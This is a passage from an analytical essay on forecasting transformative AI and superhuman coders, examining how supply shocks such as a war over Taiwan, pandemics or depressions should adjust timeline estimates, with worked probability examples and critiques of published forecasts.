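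That answers the objection about timing but leaves another problem. The paper raises its estimates of the risks of war and engineered pandemics partly because AGI would frighten rival governments and make pathogens easier to design. For this to happen before transformative AGI, a less useful form of AGI has to come first. The authors expect expensive AGI to arrive well before affordable AGI, but then the extra risk applies only to the years between the two, not to the whole period up to 2043.

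The same critic pointed out that the fifth condition assumes an enormous expansion of chip production. Many of the new fabs would probably be outside Taiwan, so a war in Taiwan would do less damage. The authors called this a great criticism and said they might have relied too much on the present distribution of plants. Production has since begun to spread, but slowly. TSMC still plans to build about 70% of its next group of plants in Taiwan.

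Another critic doubted that losing TSMC would matter much, since Samsung seemed only one generation of technology behind and Intel two. The authors answered that they expected the loss to delay progress by a few years, not end it. Nvidia would have to outbid Samsung's other customers, adapt its designs to a new process and solve the early production problems. Samsung would then need more fabs to replace TSMC's volume. Events since 2023 support this reply. Samsung and Intel had 2 nm products on the market before TSMC in early 2026, but neither could come close to replacing TSMC's output of AI chips.

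In the same discussion, the authors suggested that a delay of a few years might have a 50% chance of pushing transformative AGI past 2043, lower than the 75% in the paper. Using 50% raises the chance of avoiding derailment by war to 80%, and the final result from 0.40% to 0.46%. Removing war altogether would raise the final result only to 0.57%.

A more damaging criticism was that the paper counts only the surprises that slow AI down. An international race, a scientific breakthrough by an early AGI or an investment boom could speed it up. If each of these had a 5% chance of putting a slow-moving world back on course for 2043, the chance of at least one would be:

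1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

That alone would raise the forecast from 0.4% to about 14%. Using 1% for each would give a forecast of about 3%. The authors agreed that including such events was reasonable and that it led to much higher numbers.

The effect is large because the original forecast is so low. If the forecast were 50%, a 14% chance of success in the cases it counted as failures would add only 7 percentage points. Still, the criticism applies to supply shocks too, because a shock can provoke a response that speeds up the leading project. For instance, a blockade of Taiwan might frighten the US government into giving one developer most of the country's compute.

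### The capability assumptions after three years

Nobody can grade a forecast for 2043 yet, but some of its assumptions about AI already look too pessimistic. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took the human brain as the best guide to how much compute AGI would need. They estimated that a brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ at its peak, and chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025:

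20 million × 10¹⁵ = 2 × 10²² operations a second

2 × 10²² ÷ (10²⁰ to 10²¹) = 20 to 200 brains

By this measure, all those chips together could match the thinking of 20 to 200 people. They already seem to do much more useful work than that. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), estimates that AI makes software engineers at AI companies about twice as fast, and the same chips also serve millions of other users.

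The comparison isn't conclusive. Current AI can't do nearly all human jobs, and the paper allowed for an error of four orders of magnitude in either direction. Kokotajlo's estimate is also uncertain. A METR study found speedups of only 1.04-fold to 1.2-fold, though METR thought these figures were too low because of the participants it attracted.

Longer time horizons are another reason to raise the paper's figures for algorithms and learning. By 2026, METR had measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for one system. The conditions for robots and chip production are still unresolved, and coding tests provide little evidence about either.

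If the first three conditions had chances of 95%, 80% and 50%, and the others stayed the same, the forecast would be about 4%. Without the risks of war, pandemics and depressions, it would be 6.6%. These shocks would still cut the forecast by 40%, but that would be 2.6 percentage points instead of 0.3. Estimates of the risk of war therefore change the forecast more when the technical obstacles are smaller.

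Faster progress also leaves less time for a war to interrupt it. The paper therefore advised readers who expected transformative AGI within five or ten years to reduce the derailment estimates substantially.

### Adjusting by judgment in AI 2027

*AI 2027* describes a future in which AI overtakes human experts within a few years. The research behind it includes a forecast of the first "superhuman coder". FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) defines this as an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

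AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) used two models, one that extended the trend in time horizons and another that started from AI test scores and added the time needed to get from good scores to reliable work inside a company. The forecasters then gave an "all-things-considered" date, which also allowed for factors such as geopolitics and the economy. The table shows their median dates from April 2025. Its final column comes from *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*.

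| Forecaster | Time-horizon model | Test-score model | All things considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| FutureSearch's forecasters | Not available | 2032 | 2033 |

Judgment added one to three years to the models' dates, but supply shocks can explain only a small part of that. A 15% chance of a three-year delay moves the average date by:

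0.15 × 3 = 0.45 years, or about five months

A median would shift by about as much as an average. Lifland's date would move by two or three years only if a three-year delay were likely or nearly certain. He later explained that he had moved his date mainly to allow for "unknown unknowns" and flaws in the model.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters have since admitted that they gave such slowdowns little thought. Their supporting documents had implied that they adjusted for non-technical causes of delay, but according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, some of them had assumed the opposite.

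The scenario mentions a war over Taiwan, but only as a possible reaction to AI. China's leaders consider an invasion or blockade because the United States has so much more compute. The scenario doesn't explore a war that starts over Taiwan's political status and disrupts AI as a side effect.

Judgment has an advantage over a list of conditions because it can allow for events nobody thought to list. Seven forecasters from the group Samotsvety estimated the chances of disasters that would kill more than a million people in a single year within the next decade. They gave 23% to war, 22% to a natural pandemic, and 21% to something missing from their list, even though they had tried to include everything plausible. A forecaster who multiplied together only the named risks would leave out that last category.

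### Leaving shocks out

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts would describe what happens if AI development goes "as fast as is technically feasible." *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives government intervention as an example of what these forecasts leave out. They presumably also leave out a war that cut off the supply of chips. The forecasters think this approach is more informative than guessing at the chances of various slowdowns.

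The change makes it easier to see where people disagree, because two readers can accept the same technical forecast and have different views about Taiwan. But others may repeat the forecast date without the condition. One of the forecasters, Brendan Halstead, gives a 60% chance that AI will be able to take over coding by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. Neither figure allows for wars, regulation or other interruptions, so the actual chances are lower.

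*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* had already criticized forecasters for leaving out wars without saying so. It accepts that a model can reasonably ignore outside shocks, but argues that forecasters should state this clearly and estimate the chance of any reasonably likely shock. The AI Futures Project's earlier forecasts did not mention a conflict. In another scenario it cites, China does not blockade Taiwan until 2034, and only after American cyberattacks on China's AI program. The August change made the omission explicit, but the new forecasts still don't include an estimate of how likely a slowdown is.

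The usual defense of ignoring war is that short timelines leave little time for one. The post's author agrees that ignoring an unrelated war was reasonable when many people expected AI to take off around 2027, but forecasts had moved later by the time of the post. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. With Lifland's settings, it gave 2031 for that milestone and 2034 for superintelligence.

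Kokotajlo said this misrepresented his views, and the author changed the post to refer only to some of the forecasters. Another commenter thought the correction made little difference. By that commenter's reading, neither Kokotajlo nor Lifland gave more than a 27% chance of automated coding by January 2028, so a war in 2027 would probably still come first.

FutureSearch reports that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts to later dates during 2025 and back to earlier ones at the start of 2026. In November, the AI Futures Project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All."

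The strength of the defense depends on the expected date and on the annual risk of war. The superforecasters' 14% over five years works out at about 3% a year, while the prices on the prediction market Manifold implied about 10% a year for 2028 and 2029. If the risk is the same every year, the chance that a war starts before AI reaches the milestone is:

| Years until the milestone | 3% a year | 10% a year |
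|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10% |
| 3 | 9% | 27% |
| 5 | 14% | 41% |
| 10 | 26% | 65% |

Someone who expects the milestone within a year can leave out war without much error, but the omission is hard to justify for a milestone five or ten years away, even at the lower rate. A war can also do less harm when the milestone is close, because developers will already have installed most of the chips they need.

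### A worked example

Suppose a forecast that leaves out supply shocks gives AI a 35% chance of reaching some milestone by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance by the end of 2031. Suppose also that there is a 15% chance of a shock at the end of 2028 that would delay any later arrival by three years.

In the 85% of cases without a shock, the forecast for 2031 stays at 50%. If the shock happens, AI that would have reached the milestone between 2029 and 2031 now reaches it between 2032 and 2034. Only the 35% of arrivals before the shock still count by the end of 2031, so the new forecast is:

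0.85 × 50% + 0.15 × 35% = 47.75%

Multiplying the original forecast by the chance of no shock gives a lower number:

0.85 × 50% = 42.5%

The second calculation treats the shock as derailing the entire forecast. That is a mistake here, because it also removes 15% of the arrivals before the end of 2028, and in those cases AI has already reached the milestone when the shock hits.

A correct derailment calculation removes only the arrivals that would have come after the shock. If the shock stopped those forever, the forecast for 2031 would again be 47.75% (35% + 0.85 × 15%). A three-year delay gives the same forecast for 2031 as a permanent halt, because either would prevent all arrivals from 2029 to 2031. The two forecasts differ only for later years.

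To see the difference, suppose the original forecast continues to 60% by the end of 2034 and 66% by the end of 2037.

| By the end of | Original forecast | Three-year delay | Permanent halt | Whole forecast × 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 35% | 35% | 35% | 29.75% |
| 2031 | 50% | 47.75% | 47.75% | 42.5% |
| 2034 | 60% | 58.5% | 56.25% | 51% |
| 2037 | 66% | 65.1% | 61.35% | 56.1% |

The general formula for a delay, for any date t after the shock, is:

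new F(t) = (1 − p) × F(t) + p × F(the later of s and t − D)

F(t) is the original chance of reaching the milestone by date t, p is the chance of the shock, s is the date of the shock, and D is the length of the delay. For a permanent halt, the last term is always p × F(s).

Allowing for a possible shock that would set AI back by three years moves the median date from the end of 2031 to about August 2032, if the chances rise steadily between the dates in the table. The median moves by only seven or eight months because the shock probably won't happen and might come too late to matter.

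The delay calculation suits an earthquake, a short blockade or any other shock from which chip production recovers. The permanent halt is for events that end development for the whole forecast period, such as a lasting international ban after a war. Multiplying the whole forecast works only if AI has almost no chance of reaching the milestone before the shock. This was roughly true for Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who expected transformative AGI to arrive near the end of their 20-year period, if at all. The method would be wrong for a forecast with a large chance of reaching the milestone in the next two years.

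The effect on the forecast also depends on the date of the shock and the length of the delay. If the 15% chance of a shock is divided equally among the ends of 2028, 2029 and 2030, the forecast for 2031 falls by 1.5 points instead of 2.25, because arrival is more likely to come before the shock. If any shock still comes at the end of 2028 but the delay lasts one year, the forecast falls by 0.75 points. Both figures assume that the chance of arrival rises by 5 points a year from 2029 to 2031.

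### Shocks that depend on AI progress

The example assumes that a shock is equally likely whether AI advances quickly or slowly. That is reasonable for an earthquake but less so for a war. A government might attack because a rival was close to a breakthrough, which would make the shock most likely just when it could prevent that breakthrough.

Suppose the chance of a shock is 40% in the cases where AI would otherwise have reached the milestone between 2029 and 2031, and about 11% in all others. The overall chance is still 15%. The forecast for 2031 now falls by:

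15% × 0.40 = 6 percentage points

It drops to 44%, compared with 47.75% when the shock is independent of AI progress. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the chance of war and the length of the delay but still disagree about the result.

One Samotsvety forecaster gave numbers for this connection. The forecaster put the chance of superintelligence within ten years at about 40%. The chance of a war that kills more than a million people in a year was about 60% if superintelligence arrives and 25% if it doesn't. Together these give:

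0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 39%

Superintelligence arrives in about 62% (0.24 ÷ 0.39) of the cases with a war, compared with 40% of all cases. War and rapid AI progress tend to occur together in these numbers, but this doesn't mean that war speeds up AI, or that 60% is the right figure for derailment. Some of those wars would start after superintelligence arrived, too late to delay it. Others could kill a million people without affecting chip supply, while a bloodless blockade of Taiwan could stop most of it.

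Rapid progress can also make an ordinary fire or earthquake more harmful, because strong demand for AI chips leaves fabs with no spare capacity.

Shocks may also depend on one another. A war over Taiwan could cause a depression, so counting both in full might count some of the same delay twice. The error would be small in the 2023 paper. If war caused every depression severe enough to derail AGI, the paper's estimate of the chance of avoiding all three shocks would rise from 60% to 63%.

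### Forecasting what happens after a shock

Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by asking what would happen to AI if a particular shock occurred. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends building forecasts around such conditional questions. A government can learn little from a bare probability about whether a policy would change the outcome. The review also calls for thorough planning for a crisis over Taiwan, even if leaders think one is unlikely.

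Whitfill and colleagues estimate how slower growth in compute would affect time horizons, but the slowdown in their forecast comes from OpenAI's spending plans rather than a war. Epoch AI analyzed a specific shock, the Iran war, but rated its effects on AI as low, medium or high without estimating a delay.

Prediction platforms could supply the missing estimates of how much supply shocks would delay AI. Forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone should already allow for war, since they concern the actual date, but they don't show how much war changes that date. In May 2023, forecasters on the platform Metaculus gave a 40% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2035, but that number alone doesn't show how they thought an invasion would affect AI. Metaculus could find out by asking for two dates for the same milestone, one if Taiwan's chip exports stop for a year before 2030 and one if they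 don't.

Even then, the lost chips might not explain the whole gap between the two dates. If forecasters thought China was more likely to blockade Taiwan when American AI was advancing quickly, their dates for a world with a blockade would assume faster progress beforehand. The gap would then understate how much a blockade would slow AI.
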